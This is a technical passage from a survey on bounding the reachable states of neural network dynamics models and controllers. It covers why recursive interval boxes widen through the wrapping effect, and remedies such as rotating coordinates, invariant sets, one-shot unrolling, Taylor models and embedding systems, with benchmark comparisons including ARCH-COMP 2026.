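The spectral radius ρ of a matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and it gives the long-run growth factor per step. In the long run, the true sets therefore scale by ρ(A) per step, while the recursive boxes scale by ρ(|A|), which is never smaller. In the rotation example, these factors are 0.9 and 1.27, so the true sets shrink while the boxes grow. If A has no negative entries, |A| = A and the boxes are the tightest possible at every step.

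The gap can be much larger in practice. Revol takes a simple digital filter,

xₙ = 1.8xₙ₋₁ − 0.9xₙ₋₂ + a small multiple of the input,

for which ρ(A) is about 0.949 and ρ(|A|) about 2.208. Simulated values settle near 14. The interval for xₙ starts with a width of 0.1, but its width is 117 by step 10 and about 10³³ by step 100.

A damped pendulum near its resting position has the same problem. With suitable units, position p, velocity v and damping c, a simple model is

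p′ = p + v·dt

v′ = v − (p + cv)·dt

For a short enough time step, every true trajectory comes to rest. The pendulum swings back because the two off-diagonal terms, +dt and −dt, have opposite signs. Taking absolute values turns both into +dt, and the largest eigenvalue becomes 1 + ½(√(c² + 4) − c)·dt. This is above 1 no matter how strong the damping c is, so the recursive boxes grow. Re-boxing after every step therefore prevents even CROWN from proving that the model comes to rest.

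### Relaxation error and wrapping

Relaxation error arises within each step, while wrapping arises between steps. Branching on neurons until all of them are stable would remove the relaxation error but not the wrapping. The rotation example has no relaxation error, yet its boxes are still 32 times too wide.

Starting from a small enough box nearly eliminates relaxation error because most ReLUs are stable on it, but wrapping still widens the box by a factor of √2 per turn, whatever its size.

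Bounds also lose precision when the reachable set is curved, as Zhang and Yap illustrate with an example of Eijgenraam's. Each point (x, 0) moves to (x, x²), so the line segment from x = −1 to x = 1 becomes an arc of a parabola. Any convex set that contains the arc's ends, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), must also contain their midpoint (0, 1), which differs from every reachable state by at least 0.618 in at least one coordinate. Boxes, zonotopes and single polyhedra are all convex, so any of them that encloses the arc includes this point, even if the step itself is calculated exactly. Re-boxing at every step can then amplify this initial loss.

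### How errors accumulate

A simple recursion shows how the errors add up. Let wₜ be the width of the box's widest side at step t. Suppose that two states that differ by at most d in every coordinate always have predictions that differ by at most L·d in every coordinate. The exact set of next states then has width at most L·wₜ. If the one-step bounds add at most e of fresh error,

wₜ₊₁ ≤ L·wₜ + e.

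Each error e then grows by the factor L at every later step. After T steps,

w_T ≤ L^T·w₀ + e(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = L^T·w₀ + e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

where the last form requires L ≠ 1. The table takes w₀ = 0.2 and e = 0.01.

| Growth factor L | Behaviour of the bound | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Settles at e/(1 − L) = 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Grows by e per step, to w₀ + eT | 0.70 |
| 1.1 | Grows exponentially | 35.1 |

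When L is above 1, a tighter relaxation helps little. Halving e in the last row lowers the bound from 35.1 to 29.3. If both w₀ and e are cut to a tenth, the bound takes only about 24 more steps to reach any given width, because 1.1²⁴ is roughly 10.

In the rotation example, e is 0 and L is 1.27, and the boxes grow exactly as fast as the formula allows. The model shrinks the straight-line distance between every pair of states, but the growth factor L still exceeds 1 because it is based on coordinate-by-coordinate differences.

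In a real network, the relaxation error e grows with the width w of the box. For an unstable ReLU, the largest gap between the function and its upper line is at most a quarter of the width of the preactivation interval, so the error acts like an increase in L. For smooth functions such as tanh, the error on small boxes is roughly proportional to the square of the width. With e = cw², the box shrinks only while w is below (1 − L)/c. Above that width, it grows by more at each step, so an analysis with L below 1 can still fail if the starting box is too large.

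### Growth factors from the weights

Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, derive a limit on this growth from the network's weights. They define the excess width of an interval bound as the width of the computed output box minus the width of the exact output set. For a network with m layers and an input box of width w, they prove that the excess width is at most γw, where

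γ = ξᵐ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖⋯‖W_m‖

and ξ is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh. The proof is short. The excess cannot be larger than the computed width itself, and each layer multiplies that width by at most ξ‖W‖.

The theorem does not specify which norm ‖W‖ is. Width here means the length of a box's longest side, so ‖W‖ has to be the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The theorem fails with the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If the ten rotations above are the ten layers of a linear network, the spectral norm gives γ = 0.349, which would limit the excess half-width to 0.349, but the actual excess is 10.8. The row-sum norm gives γ = 11.2, which is consistent with that excess.

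The excess is at most γw, so narrowing the input box lowers this limit in proportion, which is one reason to split the input. But γ can be very large. If each row of a weight matrix holds 100 weights of size 0.1, its row sum is 10, and three such layers give γ = 1,000 for a single step of the model.

Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, estimate how much of this growth reflects the true outputs. They model linear layers as random orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances, as a rough picture of a freshly initialised deep network. With n neurons per layer, IBP multiplies the width of a cube by about √(2n/π) at every layer. The smallest box containing the true outputs is only about √(2n/π) times as wide as the input, however many layers there are. For n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after five layers the IBP box is roughly 32,000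 times as wide as the input, while the smallest possible box is about 8 times as wide.

Their experiments used trained image classifiers. They placed a box of possible pixel values around each image and compared the IBP bounds on the output with those from two methods that keep linear relations. These were affine arithmetic, which is essentially zonotope propagation, and doubletons, the Lohner-type sets described below. To get a lower limit on the true width, they ran the network on 1,000 random points from each box. For images near a decision boundary, IBP often returned probability intervals of width 1, which carry no information, even for moderately sized boxes. On the medium and large networks for handwritten digits, the affine arithmetic bounds were close to the sampled limit. The gap between the methods was smaller for networks trained with IBP, and it narrowed further as the training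 boxes grew.

These results support the theorem's point that relations between neurons matter, but the main experiments compare the two methods with IBP, not with CROWN, which also keeps such relations within a network. In a recursive analysis of a dynamics model, CROWN loses these relations at the end of each step.

### Long rollouts

Bounds can become too wide over a long simulation even when the starting set is almost a single point. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) studied controllers for two standard tasks, balancing a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The dynamics were hand-written equations, and the controllers were neural networks or short formulas. They used an evolutionary search to look for trajectories that stayed away from the goal and accumulated a large penalty. They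 then had to prove with interval arithmetic that each trajectory was real and not an artefact of rounding.

The width came mainly from rounding at the start, and it increased with every step. For one 1,000-step trajectory of the pendulum, the proof needed numbers with at least 163 bits of precision, compared with 53 in ordinary double-precision arithmetic. If an initial error of about 2⁻¹⁶³ grew to about 1, it grew by an average of 12% per step. Some of that growth may reflect real sensitivity to the starting state, which no choice of shape can remove.

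On the cart-pole task, Cyranka and colleagues proved lower bounds on the penalty over 2,000 steps for a controller with 25 neurons, but could not do so for a deep controller with layers of 400 and 300 neurons. They attribute the failure to the wrapping effect, which they say worsens with the width of the network and the length of the episode.

They could still prove that the deep controller has periodic orbits, which are trajectories that repeat forever. They wrote all the orbit's states as the unknowns of one system of equations, requiring each state to follow from the previous one under the dynamics, instead of propagating a box around the orbit. They then showed that a correction step similar to Newton's method brings any two candidate solutions near the simulated orbit closer together. The step therefore has exactly one fixed point there, which is a true orbit. Each equation covers only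 one time step, so errors do not pass from box to box along the orbit. However, the method proves only that one particular trajectory exists and does not bound all trajectories from a starting set.

### Coordinates that turn with the set

Lohner's remedy is to keep a box but let its axes turn with the set. Write the state as x = Qₜy, where y lies in a box and Qₜ is an orthogonal matrix whose columns are the box's axes. For a linear model, one step of the method is:

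1. Multiply the matrices to get AQₜ.
2. Factor the result as Qₜ₊₁R, where Qₜ₊₁ is orthogonal and R has only zeros below its diagonal. This is the QR factorisation.
3. Replace the half-widths r of the box for y with |R|r, and use the columns of Qₜ₊₁ as the new axes.

A and the change of coordinates have to be combined into one matrix before they are applied to the box, because applying them separately would re-box the result in between and lose the benefit. In the rotation example, Qₜ₊₁ absorbs the whole rotation and R is 0.9 times the identity matrix. The half-width after ten steps is then 0.349, and this bound is exact.

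The axes have to move in this example because, with any fixed axes, perpendicular or not, the enclosing parallelogram grows in the long run by a factor of at least 1.27 per step. When fixed axes suit a model, an engineer can build them into the network by multiplying the change of coordinates into the first weight matrix and its inverse into the last.

Zhang and Yap tested the method on Moore's rotating square. Their algorithm covers the true set with small boxes, none of which may extend more than 0.02 beyond it in any coordinate. With direct interval propagation, the number of boxes increased over a full turn because the algorithm had to start from ever smaller pieces. With a Lohner-type method, the number stayed at 85.

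Revol compared several methods on larger matrices, of size 10 × 10 and 100 × 100, all with ρ(A) < 1 and ρ(|A|) > 1. In theory, Lohner's method gives widths that follow ρ(A)ᵗ, times a constant that depends on how close A's eigenvectors are to being perpendicular. In the experiments, its boxes still diverged, as did plain boxes and boxes with fixed axes, usually after 30 to 50 steps. The extra interval calculations added errors, and the code used a basic QR factorisation without the column reordering that Lohner recommends.

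Affine arithmetic kept the bounds from diverging for the smaller matrices, but took about 8 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for Lohner's method. For the larger matrices, it took more than 70 seconds and also eventually diverged. The most successful approach computed a box only at every k-th step, with k large enough that ρ(|Aᵏ|) < 1, and converged in under 0.01 seconds. In the rotation example, k = 2 is enough because two 45-degree turns map an upright square to an upright square. Revol describes the approach as specific to constant linear models, though one-shot analysis applies a similar idea to networks.

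Nonlinear models also produce fresh errors at each step. A doubleton keeps these apart from the original uncertainty by representing the set as

x + Cr + Qs,

where x is a centre point and r and s range over boxes. Suppose that on the current set the network equals a linear function with matrix M plus a remainder within known bounds. The next C is then MC, with no loss. Only Qs, which collects the remainders of all earlier steps, needs a new enclosure, and the QR factorisation supplies its axes. As *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations* (2015) explains, the remainders are usually thin, so re-enclosing them adds little width. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) ranks the plain box as the least effective of the representations it lists.

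Doubletons are hard to use with neural networks because the computation per layer increases with the cube of the layer's width. Krukowski and colleagues found them unacceptably slow even for a small convolutional network on colour images. Dynamics models have few state variables but often hundreds of hidden neurons, so it may be more practical to use doubletons only between steps and bound each step with another method.

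### When the widening stops

The widths stay bounded if the model is a contraction in some norm and the analysis uses enclosures shaped like that norm's unit ball. A norm measures the length of a vector, and its unit ball is the set of vectors with length at most 1. In two dimensions, the unit ball is a square for the largest-coordinate norm and a disc for the Euclidean norm. A model is a contraction in a norm if it multiplies the distance between any two states, measured in that norm, by at most some L < 1. The width recursion then applies with that L.

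The rotation example is a contraction in Euclidean length, with L = 0.9, but not in the largest-coordinate norm, even if the axes are rescaled. A box with half-widths r₁ and r₂ becomes one in which both half-widths are 0.636(r₁ + r₂), and each later step multiplies them by 1.27, so the box bounds do not converge from any starting box. Revol recalls that, for a linear model, recursive boxes converge to the same final box from every start if ρ(|A|) < 1, and their widths diverge if ρ(|A|) > 1.

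By contrast, a disc of radius R maps to a disc of radius 0.9R, which lies inside the original. The disc of radius √2 contains the starting square, so every trajectory stays within it. After ten steps the disc's radius is 0.493, compared with a true half-width of 0.349, but this ratio does not increase with time. If each step adds an error of length at most d, a disc of radius 10d or more still maps into itself, because 0.9R + d ≤ R.

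A set X with this property is called an invariant set. If a set-valued model F satisfies

F(X) ⊆ X,

every state in X has its successor in X, and by induction so do all later states. If X also contains the starting set and no unsafe states, the model is safe for ever. The proof needs bounds for only one step, so no error accumulates. Those bounds can even be fairly loose, as long as they fit inside X.

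A regular octagon also works in place of the disc in the example, because a 45-degree turn maps it to itself before it shrinks. The octagon is defined by bounds on x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. CROWN can bound each of these combinations directly, with the final maximisation running over the octagon instead of a box. Adding bounds on x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to the box is therefore enough to replace bounds that grow without limit with a proof that holds for all time. For a nonlinear network, a suitable shape is hard to find because the local rotation and stretching vary from state to state.

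If the controller can choose its actions, the condition is weaker. A control invariant set is one in which every state has at least one permitted action that keeps the next state in the set. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, compute such sets for ReLU dynamics models. Their algorithm represents the safe region as a union of boxes and repeats these steps:

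1. Use interval bounds to rule out boxes that cannot reach the current set under any permitted action.
2. For each remaining box, use mixed-integer optimisation to look for one action that sends the whole box into the current set.
3. Halve the boxes that fail and test the halves, down to a fixed minimum size.
4. Discard the smallest boxes that still fail, and start again with the smaller set.

The procedure ends when a round discards nothing, which must eventually happen because the set can only shrink and consists of finitely many boxes of the smallest size. Every remaining box then has an action that leads back into the set, so the controller can keep the model safe indefinitely. If no boxes remain, the result is inconclusive, and a finer grid may still succeed.

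Wrapping does much less harm here because the algorithm never encloses the whole set in a single box. In the rotation example, a union of small boxes can approximate a disc. Each small box still becomes 1.27 times as wide in a step, but it moves 10% closer to the centre, so it lands inside the union if the boxes are small enough. However, the grid grows rapidly with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per coordinate, a two-variable model has 10,000 smallest boxes and a six-variable model has 10¹². Coarser boxes save memory where the test succeeds early, but the algorithm may need the full resolution near the edge of the set.

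## Keeping track of relations between steps

An analysis can reduce the wrapping effect by keeping the relations between the state's coordinates from one step to the next. It can bound several steps of the model together, as one large network, or write every later state as a function of the starting state.

Let P(X; g) be the set that a bounding method such as CROWN returns for a network g and an input set X. In this notation, recursive analysis is

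Xₜ₊₁ = P(Xₜ; f).

One-shot analysis applies it to the model composed with itself t times, always from the starting set:

Xₜ = P(X₀; fᵗ).

The composition fᵗ is an ordinary feedforward network with t times as many layers as f, because each copy of f takes the previous copy's output as its input. If actions or disturbances are uncertain, each copy also takes its own action or disturbance as an input. In the rotation example, one-shot CROWN returns the exact half-width of 0.349 after ten steps, because it multiplies the ten matrices together before taking any absolute values.

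### When one-shot bounds are tighter

One-shot analysis works from an exact description of all t steps, so its bounds should be at least as tight as those from recursive analysis. In *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) proved this for a large class of verifiers, but also found a method whose one-shot bounds can be looser.

A separable verifier finds each bound by maximising, explicitly or in effect, an output over all neuron values that satisfy a list of constraints. Each constraint describes a single operation in the network and shares no auxiliary variables with the others. Exact mixed-integer methods, linear programs (LPs) that enclose each ReLU between straight lines, and CROWN's backward substitution are all separable. By the theorem, the one-shot set lies inside the recursive one for any separable verifier.

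The recursive analysis can't give a lower upper bound than the one-shot analysis, as the two-step case shows. A feasible point of the one-shot problem consists of a starting state x₀ and neuron values that lead through an intermediate state x₁ to a final state x₂ without violating a constraint. In the recursive problem, x₁ only has to lie in the box X₁, whose limits come from separate optimisations over the first step. So for each face of the box, some feasible first step must go at least as far in that direction as x₁ does, but different faces may use different starting states. Every feasible point of the one-shot problem meets this requirement, because its own first step can serve for all the faces. The recursive analysis therefore maximises x₂ over a larger set of points.

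The proof keeps the constraints on each neuron fixed. In practice, the lines around a ReLU depend on the range of its preactivation, which is usually narrower in a one-shot analysis. A narrower range never loosens an LP bound. With CROWN, however, it can lead the area rule to pick a different lower slope, which may make the final bound worse, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover that case.

Forward linear propagation can give wider boxes in one shot than recursively. Chen and colleagues found this over two steps with a ReLU network trained to imitate a Rayleigh–Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables. On the same network, backward propagation gave tighter boxes in one shot, as the theorem predicts. Chen and colleagues could not find a separable optimisation problem that forward propagation solves.

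The two-layer network from the discussion of forward propagation, whose output is always 1, shows how this can happen. Suppose it is used as a dynamics model with the starting set [−1, 1] and α = 0. After one step, forward propagation places x₁ between (1 − x₀)/2 and (3 + x₀)/2, so in [0, 2]. A recursive analysis restarts from [0, 2], where every ReLU is stable, and correctly returns 1. One-shot analysis keeps the two functions of x₀. The second step computes (x₁ + 1) − x₁, and one-shot analysis bounds this by substituting the lower function for one x₁ and the upper function for the other, which gives [−1, 3]. Boxing x₁ helps here because x₁ becomes the input to the second step, which leaves no gap between its lower and upper functions for the subtraction to double.

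### What unrolling costs

Chen and colleagues tested the theorem on a cart that balances a pole, a system with four state variables. In the first test, a single ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons represented both the cart and its controller, and predicted the state 0.05 seconds ahead. They solved an LP for each bound. The one-shot boxes were still informative after 30 steps, but the recursive boxes became far too loose within 8. Computing the boxes for those first 8 steps took 161.3 seconds with the one-shot method and 3.1 seconds with the recursive method.

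The second test used backward linear propagation on a different model of the cart, which combined a linear part, a tanh network for the remaining dynamics and a separate ReLU controller. The one-shot boxes were again tighter, but both kinds became too loose after three steps. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the relaxation, which is weaker than an LP's. The two tests aren't directly comparable because the second also added an unknown disturbance of up to 0.05 to every coordinate at every step. The starting box was only 0.05 to 0.3 wide, and the disturbance alone added 0.1 to each width per step.

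Unrolling removes the wrapping between steps but not the relaxation error, which accumulates over t times as many layers. It also takes more computation. CROWN's computation grows with the square of the number of layers, so bounding T steps in one shot takes roughly T times as much as bounding them recursively. In the three-step test, the one-shot analysis took 2.22 seconds and the recursive one took 1.01 seconds. With LPs, the one-shot analysis took 52 times as long over eight steps. Exact methods can take even longer, because their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of unrolled steps.

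### Blocks of steps

An intermediate scheme unrolls k steps, encloses the result in a box and starts again from that box. With CROWN, this takes about k times as much computation as a step-by-step analysis. Chen and colleagues recommend unrolling as many steps as time and memory allow. For linear models, a fixed k can stop the boxes from growing, as in Revol's experiments.

Another option is to keep the steps separate but describe the intermediate sets with more inequalities. Each extra inequality narrows the set of intermediate states that the next step has to cover. On the two-dimensional oscillator, Chen and colleagues compared four-sided boxes with eight-sided polygons and found a smaller gap between recursive and one-shot bounds with the polygons. With many state variables, it is hard to know which inequalities to add.

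The length of the blocks can also vary along the trajectory. OVERT, a 2022 verifier by Sidrane and three colleagues, handles hand-written nonlinear dynamics with a ReLU controller. It rewrites the dynamics using functions of one variable, encloses each of these between piecewise linear functions, and passes the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. Sidrane and colleagues combined long unrolled jumps with single steps that filled in the sets between them, and they tuned the schedule by hand for each problem.

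Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, automated this choice and called the method temporal refinement. The user sets a time budget, and the algorithm works in two phases:

1. In the search phase, it bounds one step from the starting set, then two steps in one shot, then three, and so on. After each query it estimates how long the rest of the analysis would take.
2. When one more step would exceed the budget, it switches to the jump phase. It covers the remaining steps in blocks of roughly equal length, each no longer than the longest query so far.

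The search phase makes the early sets as tight as possible because early errors have the most time to grow. With an unlimited budget, the algorithm never leaves this phase, and the analysis is purely one-shot.

Sidrane and Tumova divided the total volume of the computed boxes by that of boxes drawn around a million sampled trajectories. For a car with a 100-neuron controller, single-step computation took 10 seconds and gave a ratio of 37.7. OVERT's hand-tuned schedule reduced the ratio to 4.90 in 400 seconds, and temporal refinement reduced it to 3.89 in 117 seconds. Volume exaggerates the difference because it multiplies the errors in all the coordinates. By side length, the single-step boxes were 1.88 times as large as the sampled ones, and the refined boxes were 1.28 times as large. Temporal refinement was 21% faster than the hand-tuned schedule on a pendulum and 24% faster on another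 standard test system, with about the same error. A larger time budget usually, but not always, gave tighter sets, and a slow solver query could overrun the budget.

### Taylor models

Unrolling keeps the relations between steps by repeating the whole calculation from the start. A Taylor model keeps them in a formula that the analysis can extend step by step. It consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that, for every x in a box D,

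g(x) ∈ p(x) + I,

where g is the function that the Taylor model encloses. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed the arithmetic. Adding two Taylor models adds the polynomials and the intervals. Multiplying them can produce terms above a chosen degree, and a bound on these terms goes into the new interval, which limits the length of the polynomial.

In reachability analysis, the variables of p are the coordinates of the starting state x₀, and the state after t steps has the form pₜ(x₀) + Iₜ. Because all coordinates of the later state are functions of the same variables, this form keeps track of how they depend on one another. Only the width of Iₜ measures lost precision. A Taylor model with a narrow interval can describe a large set, even a curved one like the parabolic arc, which no convex shape encloses tightly.

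Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) demonstrated the benefit early, in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*. Their example was TORA, a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight that a 300-neuron network controls from inside the cart. The starting box was 0.01 wide in every coordinate. When they passed only the range of the network's output to the analysis of the cart, the bounds became unusable after 2 control steps, but when they passed a polynomial in the state plus an error interval, the analysis covered all 20. They fitted the polynomial to samples of the network's output and then used optimisation to prove a bound on its error, which is slow for systems with many variables.

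*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) instead builds the Taylor model layer by layer. Weighted sums are exact in Taylor model arithmetic. The tool approximates each activation function with a polynomial over the neuron's current range and adds an interval that covers the error.

For ReLU it uses Bernstein polynomials, which are weighted averages of the function's values at evenly spaced points. ReLU is convex, so its Bernstein polynomials never fall below it, and on a range that includes zero, the largest gap is the polynomial's value at zero. Shifting the polynomial down by half this gap centers the error interval on zero. On [−1, 1], the degree-1 polynomial is the chord (x + 1)/2, and its gap of ½ gives the Taylor model ¼ + ½x ± ¼, the same as the zonotope rule. The degree-2 polynomial is ¼(x + 1)², and its gap of ¼ reduces the error interval to ±⅛.

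The polynomial that approximates a neuron most tightly isn't always the best one for the network. Wang and colleagues compare two cubic approximations of the sigmoid on the same range, one with an error interval about half as wide as the other's. When the input is a Taylor model with an interval of ±0.1, the approximation with the narrower error interval gives an output interval of about ±0.047, while the other gives ±0.025. For smooth activation functions, the tool therefore tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps whichever gives the narrower result after substitution.

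### Symbolic remainders

Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic still treats the error intervals as boxes, so they suffer from wrapping and the dependency problem. In the earlier two-layer network that always returns 1, the first layer gives z = ¼ + ½x₀ ± ¼, and the output is (z + 1) − z. The polynomials cancel, but interval arithmetic adds the widths of the two error intervals, so the result is 1 ± ½. After a second step it is 1 ± 1, and after a third it is 1 ± 2.

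Symbolic remainders prevent this by postponing the interval calculation. When an activation function in layer j adds an error interval Jⱼ, the method stores Jⱼ unevaluated, along with the matrix that later layers apply to it. If Mᵢ is the linear part of layer i, the total error after that layer is

Jᵢ + MᵢJᵢ₋₁ + MᵢMᵢ₋₁Jᵢ₋₂ + …

The method multiplies the matrices before applying them to an interval. In the example, the matrix that maps the first layer's error to the output is 1 − 1 = 0, so the method returns exactly 1. With polynomials of degree 1, the calculation is equivalent to zonotope propagation.

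Each new layer requires an update to the matrices of all earlier layers, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. POLAR-Express limits this growth by converting the stored errors into an ordinary interval at the network's output. The polynomial still links the state to x₀ across control steps, but the conversion loses the relations between the stored errors.

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with other tools on 30 verification tasks. Their simplest baseline used α,β-CROWN to bound the range of the controller's output and passed only that range to Flow*, a Taylor model tool for differential equations. It settled two tasks, both by disproving the property, while POLAR-Express settled all 30. On the hardest task, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, POLAR-Express needed about 530 seconds and no other tool succeeded. The baseline failed after three control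 steps, and the zonotope-based tool JuliaReach failed after 25. The sets computed by CORA, a tool that uses curved zonotopes, left out some simulated trajectories, so they were unsound.

The developers ran these tests themselves, but the gap between the baseline and POLAR-Express is so large that tuning is unlikely to explain it. CORA settled most of the other tasks with a sufficiently flexible shape, which is evidence that a function of the starting state isn't the only solution.

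The main obstacle to using Taylor models is the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree 3 has up to 35 coefficients with four variables and up to 455 with 12. The analysis needs one polynomial for every coordinate and for every neuron in the network.

### Models in continuous time

Some dynamics models have no fixed time step. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a network that gives the state's rate of change,

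dx/dt = f(x),

and a numerical solver turns it into predictions for any later time. Replacing the solver with a fixed number of simple steps, such as x + f(x)·dt, would give an ordinary network to which all the earlier methods apply. But the resulting bounds would hold for the discretised model, not for the differential equation, and only at the chosen moments.

Taylor model tools bound the differential equation itself by Picard iteration. The solution that starts at x₀ satisfies

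x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds.

Substituting an approximate solution into the right-hand side gives a better one. A validated time step uses this substitution first to find a polynomial and then to prove an error bound:

1. Start with the constant guess x₀ and substitute repeatedly, dropping terms above a chosen degree. The result is a polynomial p in x₀ and t.
2. Pick a trial error interval I, and substitute p + I into the right-hand side using Taylor model arithmetic. The result has the form p + J.
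3. If J lies inside I, then p + J contains the true solution throughout the time step. Otherwise, widen I or shorten the time step and try again.
4. Set t to the end of the time step and continue from the resulting Taylor model.

The test in the third step works because substitution turns every continuous function inside p + I into another function inside p + I. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that substitution leaves one of these functions unchanged, and the true solution is the only function it leaves unchanged.

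For example, take dx/dt = −x with x₀ in [0, 1], a time step of 0.1 and the polynomial p = x₀(1 − t). With the trial interval I = [−0.001, 0.006], the substitution gives p + ½x₀t² − tI. The last two terms sum to a value in [−0.0006, 0.0051], which is inside I, so the polynomial is off by at most 0.0051. The largest actual error is 0.0048.

If f is a network, step 2 requires a Taylor model of the whole network, which the layer-by-layer method can produce. The tool may have to compute this model several times per time step, and one second of simulated time can take many time steps.

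### Bounds as a larger differential equation

Interval bounds also have a continuous-time version, which requires much less computation. Imagine a box whose faces move over time. A trajectory can escape through the upper face of coordinate i only if xᵢ rises faster than the face moves while the state is on that face. It is therefore enough to move the faces according to two rules:

- The upper limit of xᵢ changes at the largest rate fᵢ takes anywhere on the upper face.
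- The lower limit of xᵢ changes at the smallest rate fᵢ takes anywhere on the lower face.

Together, the rules for all the coordinates form an ordinary differential equation with twice as many variables as the model. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, call it the embedding system and prove that its solution encloses all the model's trajectories. Simulating the system once gives a box for every moment. The proof concerns the exact solution, so a strict guarantee also has to account for the simulation's numerical error.

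The exact largest and smallest rates are hard to compute for a network, but any sound bounds on them are enough. Jafarpour and colleagues study known dynamics with a neural controller and bound the controller with CROWN in one of three ways. The simplest runs CROWN once on the whole box and uses the same output range for every face. A tighter version also runs CROWN once but evaluates the resulting linear functions separately on each face. The tightest runs CROWN again for every coordinate. For ReLU controllers, they prove that each version's box contains the box from the next.

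This method allows a box to shrink, unlike IBP on x + f(x)·dt. For dx/dt = −x, the upper face of [−1, 1] moves down and the lower face moves up.

Wrapping remains, however. For the damped pendulum, the half-widths r_p and r_v of the box change at the rates

dr_p/dt = r_v and dr_v/dt = r_p − c·r_v.

The boxes computed by an embedding system grow in the long run at the rate ½(√(c² + 4) − c). This is the continuous-time equivalent of the growth factor for recursive boxes on the same model, because an embedding system in effect computes a new box at every instant.

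Keeping track of how the controller's output depends on the system's state can still reduce the widening. If a controller brakes at high speed, treating its output as a range independent of the speed allows high speed and full acceleration at the same time. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023), combines CROWN's linear bounds on the controller with bounds on the derivatives of the dynamics, so that the controller's response can cancel part of the system's tendency to drift. The paper applies the method to a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables, far more than most Taylor model tools can handle.

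### Tests on neural ODEs

*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) compares four tools on models whose dynamics are neural networks. NNVODE, the paper's own tool, encloses the solutions in zonotopes. Flow* and JuliaReach use Taylor models. GoTube gives only statistical bounds, which hold with high probability. The table lists running times in seconds, with a limit of two hours.

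| Model | Simulated time | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 10 s | 4 | No result | 7–10 | 7–8 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 s | Timed out | 106–107 | 42–59 | 46–47 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 s | Timed out | 140 | 28 | 8 |
| Cart-pole | 2 s | Timed out | 3,066 | 36 | 835 |

JuliaReach also gave the tightest reachable sets on every benchmark except the linear spiral. GoTube's sets were usually the loosest, even though its guarantees are weaker. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried only three to five settings per tool and say that an expert might get better results, so the failures of Flow* may be partly due to its settings.

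The cart-pole times were measured with a starting uncertainty of only 0.0001, which makes them less encouraging. Run time also rose steeply with the number of state variables. On a damped oscillator, the fastest zonotope method took 34 seconds, then 146 seconds when the neural ODE had one extra state variable and 441 seconds when it had two. The three other methods tested ran out of time with two extra variables.

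### ARCH-COMP 2026

The annual ARCH competition is the closest equivalent of VNN-COMP for systems that evolve over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for neural network control systems. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware, and the organisers don't rank them. The table shows the time each tool needed for a proof on five of the benchmarks.

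| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Cart-pole | 227 s, smaller starting set | No proof | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | No proof | No proof | No proof |

The fourth tool, immrax, uses embedding systems and verified the cruise control in 0.12 seconds, but it solves a slightly different problem. In the benchmarks, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between, whereas immrax models the controller as reacting continuously. This difference can change the result, as it did on the single pendulum, where the other three tools proved the property and immrax found a trajectory that violates it.

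CROWN-Reach shows how much the link between the controller and the rest of the system matters. It combines the linear functions that CROWN computes for the controller with Flow*'s Taylor models, whereas the baseline of Wang and colleagues passed on only the controller's output range. Both studies include a TORA-type task with the same starting box, target and sigmoid controller size. The baseline reached no verdict after 218 seconds, while CROWN-Reach proved the property in 7 seconds.

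Long horizons remain difficult. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property covers 10 seconds, so the analysis must cover 500 control steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this frequent interaction between network and state widens the bounds. CORA succeeded only after shrinking every side of the starting box to 40% of its length. They attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its property, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could prove this property with the range of starting velocities halved. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. The clearest progress was in speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

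All the networks are small controllers, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The benchmarks pair each controller with a system whose equations are known, so a tool has to bound the network only once per control period and can analyse the equations with methods that predate neural networks. A neural dynamics model replaces those equations.

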